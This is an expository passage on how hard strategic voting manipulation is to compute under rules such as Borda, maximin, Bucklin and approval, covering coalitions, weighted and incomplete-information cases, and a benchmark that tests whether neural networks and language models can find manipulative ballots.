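The same argument works for k-approval, with the round fixed at k. If all t manipulators approve p, it finishes with T = s(p) + t. For p to stay ahead, a rival x can receive at most min(t, T − 1 − s(x)) further approvals, which is its allowance. The manipulators can make p the only winner exactly when no allowance is negative and the allowances add up to at least t(k−1). Group manipulation therefore takes polynomial time for every k, including plurality and veto.

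### Maximin: two ballots must share the work

Under maximin, a cycle of rivals can stop a single manipulator, because whichever of them the manipulator ranks highest gains a vote. Two manipulators can split this gain between two rivals.

Suppose six other voters vote as follows:

- p, a, b, c
- a, b, c, p
- p, b, c, a
- b, c, a, p
- c, a, b, p (two voters)

All four candidates score 2. The only parent of b is a, the only parent of c is b, and the only parent of a is c. One manipulator can raise p to 3, but the rival that the manipulator ranks highest also rises to 3.

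Two manipulators who both vote p, a, b, c raise p's score to 4, but a also gains two votes against c and ties with p. If one votes p, a, b, c and the other votes p, b, c, a, then a and b each gain only one vote, and the scores are 4 for p, 3 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so p wins alone.

In larger elections, the manipulators have to choose which cycle to share and where each ballot should break it. Xia and colleagues proved in 2009 that this is NP-complete for any fixed number of manipulators greater than one. Their proof uses the problem of finding two paths in a directed graph, one from u to u′ and one from v to v′, that share no vertices.

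In their election for two manipulators, p loses to every rival by eight votes. Both manipulators rank p first, which reduces each loss to six. So p wins alone only if every rival ends up losing to some opponent by more than six votes.

Each arrow in the graph runs from a parent to a rival that loses to it by six votes. That loss grows to eight only if both manipulators rank the rival below the parent. Two extra arrows, from u′ to v and from v′ to u, stand for losses of eight votes. For these, only one manipulator needs to rank the rival below the parent, because the loss stays at eight even if the other ranks the rival above the parent.

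Every rival needs a parent that holds it down in this way. Moving from a rival to that parent, then to the parent's own parent, and so on, must eventually lead into a cycle. The cycle has to include both extra arrows:

- If it has neither, both ballots would have to rank every member of the cycle below the one before it, all the way round, which is impossible.
- If it has one, at least one ballot must respect that arrow, and this ballot must respect all the others too, so the same contradiction arises.
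- If it has both, each ballot can respect one extra arrow and violate the other.

A cycle through both extra arrows consists of those arrows, a path from u to u′ and a path from v to v′, where the two paths share no candidates. Conversely, if two such paths exist, one manipulator can rank the candidates on the first path above those on the second, and the other can do the reverse. Both then rank the remaining rivals below suitable parents, and p is the only winner.

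### Borda: filling the gaps exactly

Under Borda, both manipulators should put p first. Each rival then has a gap, the most points it can get from the two ballots together without stopping p from winning. The manipulators must find two rankings that keep every rival's combined points within its gap.

Suppose three rivals have gaps of 3, 4 and 5, and each manipulator must give them 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. If the first manipulator follows the sorting method and gives them 1, 2 and 3 points, the remaining gaps are 2, 2 and 2, and no second ballot can fill them exactly. But if the first gives 1, 3 and 2 points, the second can fill the remaining gaps exactly by giving 2, 1 and 3.

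Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues use this to prove NP-completeness. They start from the problem of deciding whether q given numbers, which add up to q(q+1), are the sums of two orderings of 1 to q. They construct an election with one rival for each number and two extra rivals. One of the extra rivals has to be last on both ballots, and the other can safely go second. That leaves the points 1 to q on each ballot for the other q rivals, whose gaps add up to the number of points available. A successful manipulation must therefore fill every gap exactly, so the two ballots give the required orderings.

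In *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* (2011), Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the result with a different construction, which shows that the problem is hard even with only three other voters.

With two other voters, two manipulators can always make p at least a joint winner. In *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, Shen, Tang and Deng (2020) have the manipulators cast the reverses of the two other ballots, each with p moved to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m−1 points, so all candidates have 2(m−1) points before p is moved. Moving p up can only raise its score and lower the others'. If one of the two other ballots has any fixed weight greater than 1, the problem becomes NP-hard.

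### Voters with different weights

In some elections one ballot counts more than another. Shen and colleagues give the example of blockchain systems in which votes are proportional to the coins a voter owns. The greedy procedure still works for a single manipulator with a heavy ballot, but weights make the problem hard for groups, even with very few candidates.

When votes are unweighted and the number of candidates is fixed, a group of manipulators can try every combination of ballots. Only the number of manipulators casting each ballot matters, as Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*. With three candidates and 100 manipulators, there are about 97 million combinations. With weights, it also matters which manipulator casts which ballot, so the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the group.

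Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the weighted problem is NP-complete for Borda and the single transferable vote with three candidates, and for maximin and Copeland with four. Their proofs, like the one for classic Bucklin, start from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two parts that each sum to K.

For Borda, 6K−1 other voters vote a, b, p and another 6K−1 vote b, a, p. Each number in the list has a manipulator whose weight is six times that number, and these weights add up to 12K. If all the manipulators put p first, p finishes with 24K points. Candidates a and b start with 18K−3 points each, and each gains the weight of the manipulators who rank it second. To stay below p, each can gain at most 6K+2. Since the weights are all multiples of six and total 12K, a and b must each gain exactly 6K, which splits the list into two parts with equal sums.

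The proof for classic Bucklin also covers simplified Bucklin, because whenever p wins in the election it constructs, no other candidate has a majority in the deciding round. Under veto with three candidates, the other ballots can leave p so far behind that the manipulators must split their weight equally between vetoing its two rivals to make p win. Plurality remains easy to manipulate because every manipulator can vote for p.

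A group of weighted voters can work out in polynomial time how to stop a given candidate from winning under Borda, maximin and Copeland, as it can under Bucklin. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that even this task is NP-complete for the single transferable vote with four candidates.

In the table, the group column covers any number of manipulators with equal votes. A rule that is hard for one voter to manipulate is also hard for a group, since a group may have only one member. The last column lists how many candidates are enough to make manipulation hard.

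| Rule | One manipulator | Group, equal votes | Group, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P | P |
| k-approval with k ≥ 2, veto | P | P | NP-complete (3 for veto) |
| Borda | P | NP-complete from two | NP-complete (3) |
| Maximin | P | NP-complete from two | NP-complete (4) |
| Classic and simplified Bucklin | P | P | NP-complete (4) |
| Schulze | P | P | P for the co-winner goal |
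| Second-order Copeland | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Single transferable vote | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete (3) |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Baldwin | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete (3) |
| Nanson | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete (4) |

### How well simple methods do on Borda

Under Borda, REVERSE, which re-sorts the rivals for each manipulator's ballot, needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum. So if two manipulators could elect p but cannot find the right pair of ballots, REVERSE can elect p with three.

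Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues give an example where REVERSE needs the extra ballot. Two other voters vote c, a, b, p and b, c, a, p, which gives a 3 points, b 4, c 5 and p none. Ties go in the manipulators' favour. REVERSE produces the ballot p, a, b, c twice, after which a has 7 points and p has 6, so it adds a third ballot. Two manipulators are enough, because the ballots p, b, a, c and p, a, c, b bring all four candidates to 6 points. Reversing the two other voters' ballots produces these same ballots.

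Better methods plan all the manipulators' ballots together instead of filling them one at a time. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues proved that the manipulators can pool the scores from all their ballots and distribute them freely, as long as each candidate receives as many scores as there are manipulators, because the result can always be rearranged into valid ballots with the same totals. Average Fit, a method that relies on this result, divides each rival's gap below the preferred candidate's total by the number of scores the rival has yet to receive. It then gives the rival with the largest average the largest score that fits, and repeats. A simpler method, Largest Fit, gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the lowest current total.

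They tested the methods on about 64,000 random elections with 4 to 128 candidates for which they could compute the true minimum number of manipulators. In half of these elections, every ranking was equally likely, and in the other half voters tended to copy one another. The table shows how often each method found the minimum.

| Method | All rankings equally likely | Voters copy one another |
|---|---|---|
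| REVERSE | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Largest Fit | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Largest Fit has no guarantee like REVERSE's, and in the second set it sometimes used 14 more manipulators than necessary. Average Fit never did worse than REVERSE in these tests.

Shen and colleagues report that Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a similar guarantee for weighted Borda elections in 2009. Whenever a group of manipulators can win, their algorithm finds winning ballots for that group plus one extra member, whose weight equals the largest in the group. *New Approximation for Borda Coalitional Manipulation* gives a randomised method that adds no members. It finds winning ballots with high probability if the t manipulators could win by a large enough margin, on the order of t√(m log m) points.

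The same methods do worse on elimination rules. In random elections with five candidates, Average Fit found the minimum number of manipulators only 76% to 80% of the time under Baldwin's and Nanson's rules. REVERSE also loses its guarantee. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues constructed seven-candidate Baldwin elections in which it uses at least ten unnecessary manipulators for every 42 other voters, however large the election.

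## Incomplete knowledge, and how often one ballot changes the result

So far we have assumed that the manipulator knows all the other ballots. Bartholdi and colleagues defended this as the cautious assumption for anyone trying to protect an election. A real voter has only polls, past results and guesses. Under scoring rules, maximin and both Bucklin rules, a voter with partial knowledge can still find in polynomial time a ballot that is certain to elect p, if one exists. Often none does, and looking instead for a ballot that might elect p usually means solving an NP-complete problem.

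### Ballots with missing pairs

Dey and colleagues describe partial knowledge with partial rankings. For each other voter, the manipulator knows how that voter ranks some pairs of candidates but not others. A completion fills in the missing pairs, so that every voter has a full ranking. A manipulator could then have one of three goals:

- **Strong manipulation:** a ballot that makes p win in every completion.
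- **Weak manipulation:** a ballot that makes p win in at least one completion.
- **Opportunistic manipulation:** a ballot that makes p win in every completion in which any ballot could.

In the seven-voter election, suppose the manipulator knows that the voter with the ballot a, p, c, b ranks a first and p second, but does not know how this voter ranks b and c. Under Borda, if the voter ranks c above b, the ballot p, c, b, a elects p alone, as before. If the voter ranks b above c, then a and b each have 12 points from the other ballots. Since p can reach only 13, the manipulator would have to rank both a and b last, which is impossible. The ballot p, c, b, a is therefore a weak and an opportunistic manipulation but not a strong one. It is a strong manipulation under maximin, because the contest between b and c does not affect the result, and under classic Bucklin, because the order of b and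 c does not change any top-two count.

The Borda lie can also backfire. If b turns out to be above c, the honest ballot p, a, b, c elects a by one point, while p, c, b, a leaves p and b tied on 13. If ties go against the manipulator, the lie elects their third choice instead of their second. In 2011, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia therefore studied dominating manipulations, dishonest ballots that never give the voter a worse result than honesty and sometimes give a better one. Dey and colleagues report that finding one is NP-hard for all the common rules except plurality and veto.

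Sometimes every completion allows a successful ballot, but no single ballot works in all of them. Suppose there are five candidates and two other voters under 2-approval. One votes c, d, a, b, p. The other ranks p first and c and d last, but the manipulator does not know whether a or b comes second. The manipulator's approval gives p two approvals. Candidates c and d already have one each, as does whichever of a and b is second, so to avoid a tie the manipulator must give the other approval to b if a is second and to a if b is second.

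The table shows how hard each problem is for one manipulator. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem would imply that P = NP.

| Rule | Weak | Opportunistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | P | P | P |
| k-approval, fixed k ≥ 2 | NP-complete | coNP-hard | P |
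| Borda | NP-complete | coNP-hard | P |
| Maximin | NP-complete | coNP-hard | P |
| Classic Bucklin | NP-complete | coNP-hard | P |
| Simplified Bucklin | NP-complete | – | P |

The hardness results hold even if only a small, fixed number of pairs is missing from each ballot. The row for simplified Bucklin comes from Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018). *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* defines a candidate's Bucklin score as the round in which that candidate reaches half the ballots, and does not break ties by count. The rule here requires more than half.

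### Checking one rival at a time

Strong manipulation stays easy because the manipulator can consider each rival separately. A ballot fails if some rival matches or beats p in some completion, so for each rival x the manipulator only has to check the completion that is best for x relative to p. This completion can differ from rival to rival, since one failure is enough to reject the ballot.

Under a scoring rule, the manipulator can work out the best completion for x one ballot at a time:

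- If the known pairs do not force p above x, put x as high and p as low as they allow. Both are possible at once, because a candidate who had to be above x and below p would force p above x.
- If the known pairs do force p above x, try each place that p could take, with x as close below it as possible, and keep the result with the smallest difference in points.

Adding up the differences gives d(x), the largest surplus over p that x can have on the other ballots. Place i is safe for x if d(x) + αᵢ < α₁. This is the same test as with full information, with the largest possible surplus in place of the actual one, so the manipulator can rank the rivals below p in increasing order of d(x). In the Borda example, the missing pair raises b's surplus from 1 to 2. Since a's surplus is also 2, both rivals need last place.

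Weak manipulation doesn't separate in this way, because a single completion has to keep all the rivals' scores low enough at once, and moving one rival down a ballot moves another up. The possible-winner problem, which asks whether p wins in some completion when there is no manipulator, is already NP-complete for 2-approval. Dey and colleagues reduce it to weak manipulation by adding ballots that cancel out the manipulator's vote. For each rival, they add one complete ballot that approves that rival and a dummy candidate, and they put the dummies last on all the partial ballots. Every rival gains one approval, matching the one the manipulator gives p, and the manipulator's other approval can go to an unused dummy. So p can win the new election exactly when it was a possible winner of the old one.

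Bartholdi and colleagues' cautious assumption therefore holds only in part. Missing information makes two of the three problems harder, but the third, which concerns a guaranteed win, has the same complexity as before. For that problem, missing information changes how often the answer is "yes".

### Rankings that may be off by a few swaps

Partial rankings suit a voter who is certain about some pairs and ignorant about others. A voter who has seen how people voted last time is more likely to have a complete guess for each ballot, with possible small errors anywhere in it. In *Distance Restricted Manipulation in Voting*, the manipulator has a believed ranking for each other voter. The true ranking is at most δ swaps of adjacent candidates away from the believed one, and δ can differ from voter to voter.

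Suppose the manipulator in the seven-voter election is sure of every other ballot except the one ranked a, p, c, b, which may be off by one swap.

- **Borda:** If the voter has exchanged p and c, p can reach only 12 points, which a already has. No ballot is certain to elect p alone.
- **Classic Bucklin:** After the same exchange, p has at most four ballots in round two, level with a and b. Again, no ballot is certain to work.
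- **Maximin:** The ballot p, c, b, a elects p alone after any single swap, because p always scores at least 3 while a and b stay at 2.

As with partial rankings, guaranteeing a win for one manipulator takes polynomial time for every scoring rule, maximin and both Bucklin rules. Only the safety check in the greedy procedure changes. For a scoring rule, the program takes each of the other ballots and tries all δ + 1 ways to split the δ swaps between moving p down and moving the rival up. It keeps the split that is worst for p.

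For maximin, the program tries each opponent y as the one against whom p will do worst. On every ballot where the limit allows it, the program moves p below y in as few swaps as possible and uses any remaining swaps to move the rival x up. On the other ballots, it uses all the swaps to move x up. Moving p first is always at least as damaging, because it takes one vote away from p's count against y, and the swaps it uses could have raised x's score by at most one.

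For simplified Bucklin, the program considers each round k and groups the other ballots by whether δ swaps can only push p out of the top k, only bring x into it, do both, do either but not both, or do neither. Only the ballots that allow either but not both leave a choice, and all that matters is how many are used each way, so there are at most n cases to check.

Classic Bucklin requires more information about each ballot because p's count in the previous round also matters. The published algorithm classifies each ballot by the set of outcomes its swaps can reach, which allows up to 65,536 classes, and tries every way of dividing each class among its outcomes. Its running-time bound is n raised to a power of about a million, which is polynomial but useless in practice. A program can avoid this by processing the ballots one at a time and recording which combinations of three counts are reachable: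 p's in rounds k−1 and k, and x's in round k. There are only about n³ combinations for each rival x and round k.

This method does not work for every rule that suits the greedy procedure. Copeland meets both of the procedure's conditions, yet guaranteeing a win under Copeland is coNP-hard even when each ballot may be off by only three swaps. In the proof, certain ballots each represent a set of three items. Three swaps in such a ballot can either move p below the candidates for those items or move a rival x above an opponent z, but not both. x overtakes p only if p loses to every item's candidate and x beats z. This requires a group of ballots that covers each item exactly once and leaves all the other ballots free to move x above z. The hard part is therefore deciding whether a place is safe, rather than choosing among safe rivals.

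The weak version, in which the manipulator's ballot must succeed for at least one possible set of ballots, is NP-complete for Borda and both Bucklin rules when each ballot may be off by one swap. The proof needs two swaps per ballot for k-approval with k of at least 2, and three for maximin. With a fixed number of candidates, both versions take polynomial time for any rule that treats voters equally and whose votes can be counted efficiently. So these hardness results, like the earlier ones, concern elections with many candidates.

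A ballot that works in only one of a huge number of possible elections is of little use. Most voters would rather have one that works in, say, half of them. The paper argues that its hardness results also hold for this version of the problem.

### Not knowing the voting rule

A voter may also be unsure how the organisers will count the ballots. Elkind and Erdélyi give the example of graduate students who rank candidates for a faculty job without knowing how the hiring committee will use the rankings. Similarly, members of a conference's programme committee may rank papers before the chair has chosen a method.

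If every rule on the voter's list meets the two conditions for the greedy procedure, one pass either finds a ballot that elects p under all of them or shows that none exists. The voter puts p first and computes p's final score under each rule. A rival can go in the next place only if its score there would be below p's under every rule.

In the seven-voter election, suppose the rule might be Borda, maximin or classic Bucklin. With p first, only c is safe in second place under all three rules, because under Borda a would reach 14 points there and b would reach 13, while p has 13. Then b is safe in third place under all three rules and a goes last, which gives the ballot p, c, b, a. Four ballots work under maximin and four under classic Bucklin, but only c, p, b, a and p, c, b, a work under both, and the first fails under Borda. If the rule might also be simplified Bucklin, no ballot is certain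 to elect p alone, because every ballot leads to a three-way tie under that rule.

When a run fails, one rule may have blocked candidate a and another candidate b, but Elkind and Erdélyi's printed proof assumes that one rule blocked all the remaining candidates. Applying the single-rule proof to all the rules at once fills this gap. If some ballot elects p alone under every rule, the unplaced candidate ranked highest on that ballot is safe in the next place under every rule, so the procedure would not have stopped.

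Two rules that are each easy to manipulate can be hard to manipulate in combination if they do not meet the conditions. Elkind and Erdélyi construct two variants of the single transferable vote that show this. In the first, anyone who ranks three particular candidates last, in a set order, makes their own first choice win. The second works the same way but requires the reverse order. A manipulator can often use this shortcut under either rule alone, but no ballot can rank the three candidates in both orders. Succeeding under both rules therefore requires manipulating the single transferable vote itself, which is NP-complete.

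### How often one ballot matters

In large elections, the procedure usually finds no lie that helps, because one ballot rarely decides the result. Durand cites a 2023 theorem by Lirong Xia that covers many standard rules. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability that a group of at most B of the n voters can manipulate the election is of order B/√n, as long as this is below one. For a single voter it is of order 1/√n, so manipulation is roughly a tenth as likely in an electorate 100 times as large.

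The Borda rule shows where the square root comes from. With four candidates and random rankings, the difference between two candidates' totals has a standard deviation of about 1.8√n points, or about 58 points with 1,000 voters and 577 with 100,000. Lying instead of voting honestly can shift that difference towards whichever of the two the voter prefers by at most two points (m−2 for m candidates). If the voters lean towards one ranking, the expected difference grows in proportion to n instead, and the voter's chance of changing the result falls much faster.

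Opportunities to manipulate are rare in large random elections, but not exponentially rare. *Distance Restricted Manipulation in Voting* cites proofs by Friedgut and colleagues and by Mossel and Rácz that, under any reasonable rule, even a randomly chosen ballot succeeds as a manipulation with a probability of at least one over some polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates. This result covers rules such as the single transferable vote, where finding a successful lie is NP-complete. It supports the caution of Bartholdi and colleagues, who had conceded that NP-completeness concerns only the worst case.

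Under the easy rules, a voter can always find out quickly whether a lie would help, but the answer will be yes far more often on a committee of seven than in a city of 100,000.

### Bringing more voters instead of lying

A voter who knows little about the other ballots can, instead of lying, persuade people who share their preferences to vote. This requires no information about the other ballots, or even about the rule. Berker and colleagues compare the two strategies by counting how many honest ballots a lie replaces in the worst case. They call this number manipulation leverage in the November 2026 version of their paper. The table adds the two Bucklin rules to those already compared.

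| Rule | Manipulation leverage | With 4 candidates and 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m−2 | at most 2 |
| Plurality | (n−1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Classic and simplified Bucklin | between (n−1)/2 and n−1 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Maximin | about (m−2)n/(m−1) | 667 to 669 |
| k-approval with k ≥ 2, veto | no limit | no limit |

The Bucklin row follows from bounds that Berker and colleagues proved for every rule that treats voters equally and always elects a candidate with a majority of first places. Both Bucklin rules meet these conditions, since a majority of first places ends the count in round one. Every such rule has a leverage of at least (n−1)/2. The bound does not apply to Borda, because a candidate with a majority of first places can lose under Borda.

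These figures assume that the voter has found the best lie, whereas the extra honest voters don't need to find one. Borda's low figure is also useful when all voters choose at once. Suppose that each voter can either cast one ballot of their choice or add k honest copies. Berker and colleagues show that if k is at least the leverage for every number of voters, no voter can do better by lying, whatever the others do. If a rule's leverage grows with the number of voters, there may be no k that makes universal honesty stable, even with only three voters.

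### Can neural networks and language models find the lie?

A polynomial-time algorithm is of little use to voters who don't know the algorithm or the other ballots. Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting rules in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2025). The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and each network received one of six kinds of limited information about the other votes. The networks learned to manipulate Borda comparatively easily and instant-runoff voting only with difficulty.

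That study did not test language models, the AI systems that read and write text. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for them. A model receives a voter's true ranking, the other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and has to return a ballot. A program then tries every possible ballot to find the best result the voter could have achieved, and compares that with the result of the model's ballot.

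The benchmark has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and Copeland. In approval voting, each voter approves any set of candidates. The other voters' rankings are drawn uniformly at random, but the designers kept equal numbers of elections where some lie can help and where no lie can. Each model votes under four instructions. One asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best result, a third adds a reminder that honesty matters, and a fourth casts the model as an expert in voting theory. Four models would produce 9,600 ballots.

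The June 2026 paper describes this experiment but contains no results from language models, and its researchers found no peer-reviewed study that had measured the same thing. It does contain reference figures for three simple strategies on the 300 elections in which a lie can help. Honest voting never improves the result, by definition. The exact search always does, and its winner is on average 1.26 places higher in the voter's true ranking. A random valid ballot improves the result 22% of the time, but this depends on the rule:

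| Rule | How often a random ballot helps |
|---|---|
| Borda | 12.8% |
| Approval voting | 18.7% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 29.9% |

In this table, a random ballot is least likely to succeed under Borda, yet in the neural-network study, networks with limited information learned to manipulate Borda easily. One likely reason is that successful Borda lies follow a simple pattern of ranking the strongest rivals last, and a network needs only a rough idea of who those rivals are. Successful instant-runoff lies are more common, but they depend on the order of elimination, which is hard to predict without the ballots.

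The designers limited the benchmark to five candidates so that a program could try all 120 rankings. For Borda, plurality and Copeland, the limit is unnecessary. Running the greedy procedure once for each candidate whom the voter prefers to the winner under an honest ballot gives the same best result as trying every ranking, so a benchmark could use elections with 20 candidates or more. The same applies to maximin and Bucklin, which the benchmark leaves out.

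Its instructions also limit the model's answer to just a ballot, in at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room to add up scores. A poor result under these conditions would not show that a model cannot manipulate, since a model that can run code could carry out either the search or the greedy procedure exactly.

### Manipulation by coalitions

Durand's July 2026 comparison of voting rules covers only manipulation by coalitions, so its ranking does not apply to a single manipulator. In it, an election counts as manipulable if a group of voters of any size could change their ballots to elect a candidate they all prefer to the honest winner.

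In Durand's model, each voter holds one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking uniformly at random. Each rule has a critical value of θ below which coalitions in large electorates can almost always manipulate the election, and above which they almost never can. Rules with lower critical values are therefore more resistant to manipulation.

| Rule | Critical θ for coalitions | With five candidates |
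|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/7 | 14% |
| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 23% |
| Classic Bucklin | (m−2)/(2m−2) | 38% |
| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 50% |
| Veto | 1 | 100% |

Durand compared these predictions with 11,215 elections derived from Netflix ratings and 10,044 derived from real political elections. The order of the rules in the data closely matched the predicted order, although Bucklin fitted less well. In the Netflix data, Bucklin was more manipulable than predicted with three candidates and less manipulable with more.

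Maximin is much more resistant to coalitions than Borda, although manipulation leverage ranks Borda far ahead of maximin. A Borda lie is worth only a few honest votes, but a large coalition can combine thousands of such lies, each taking several points from the same rival. Under maximin, a ballot changes a pairwise contest by at most one vote.

Durand's figures measure only whether a successful coalition exists. They don't measure whether its members could find each other or work out their ballots, and working out the ballots is NP-complete for both Borda and maximin.
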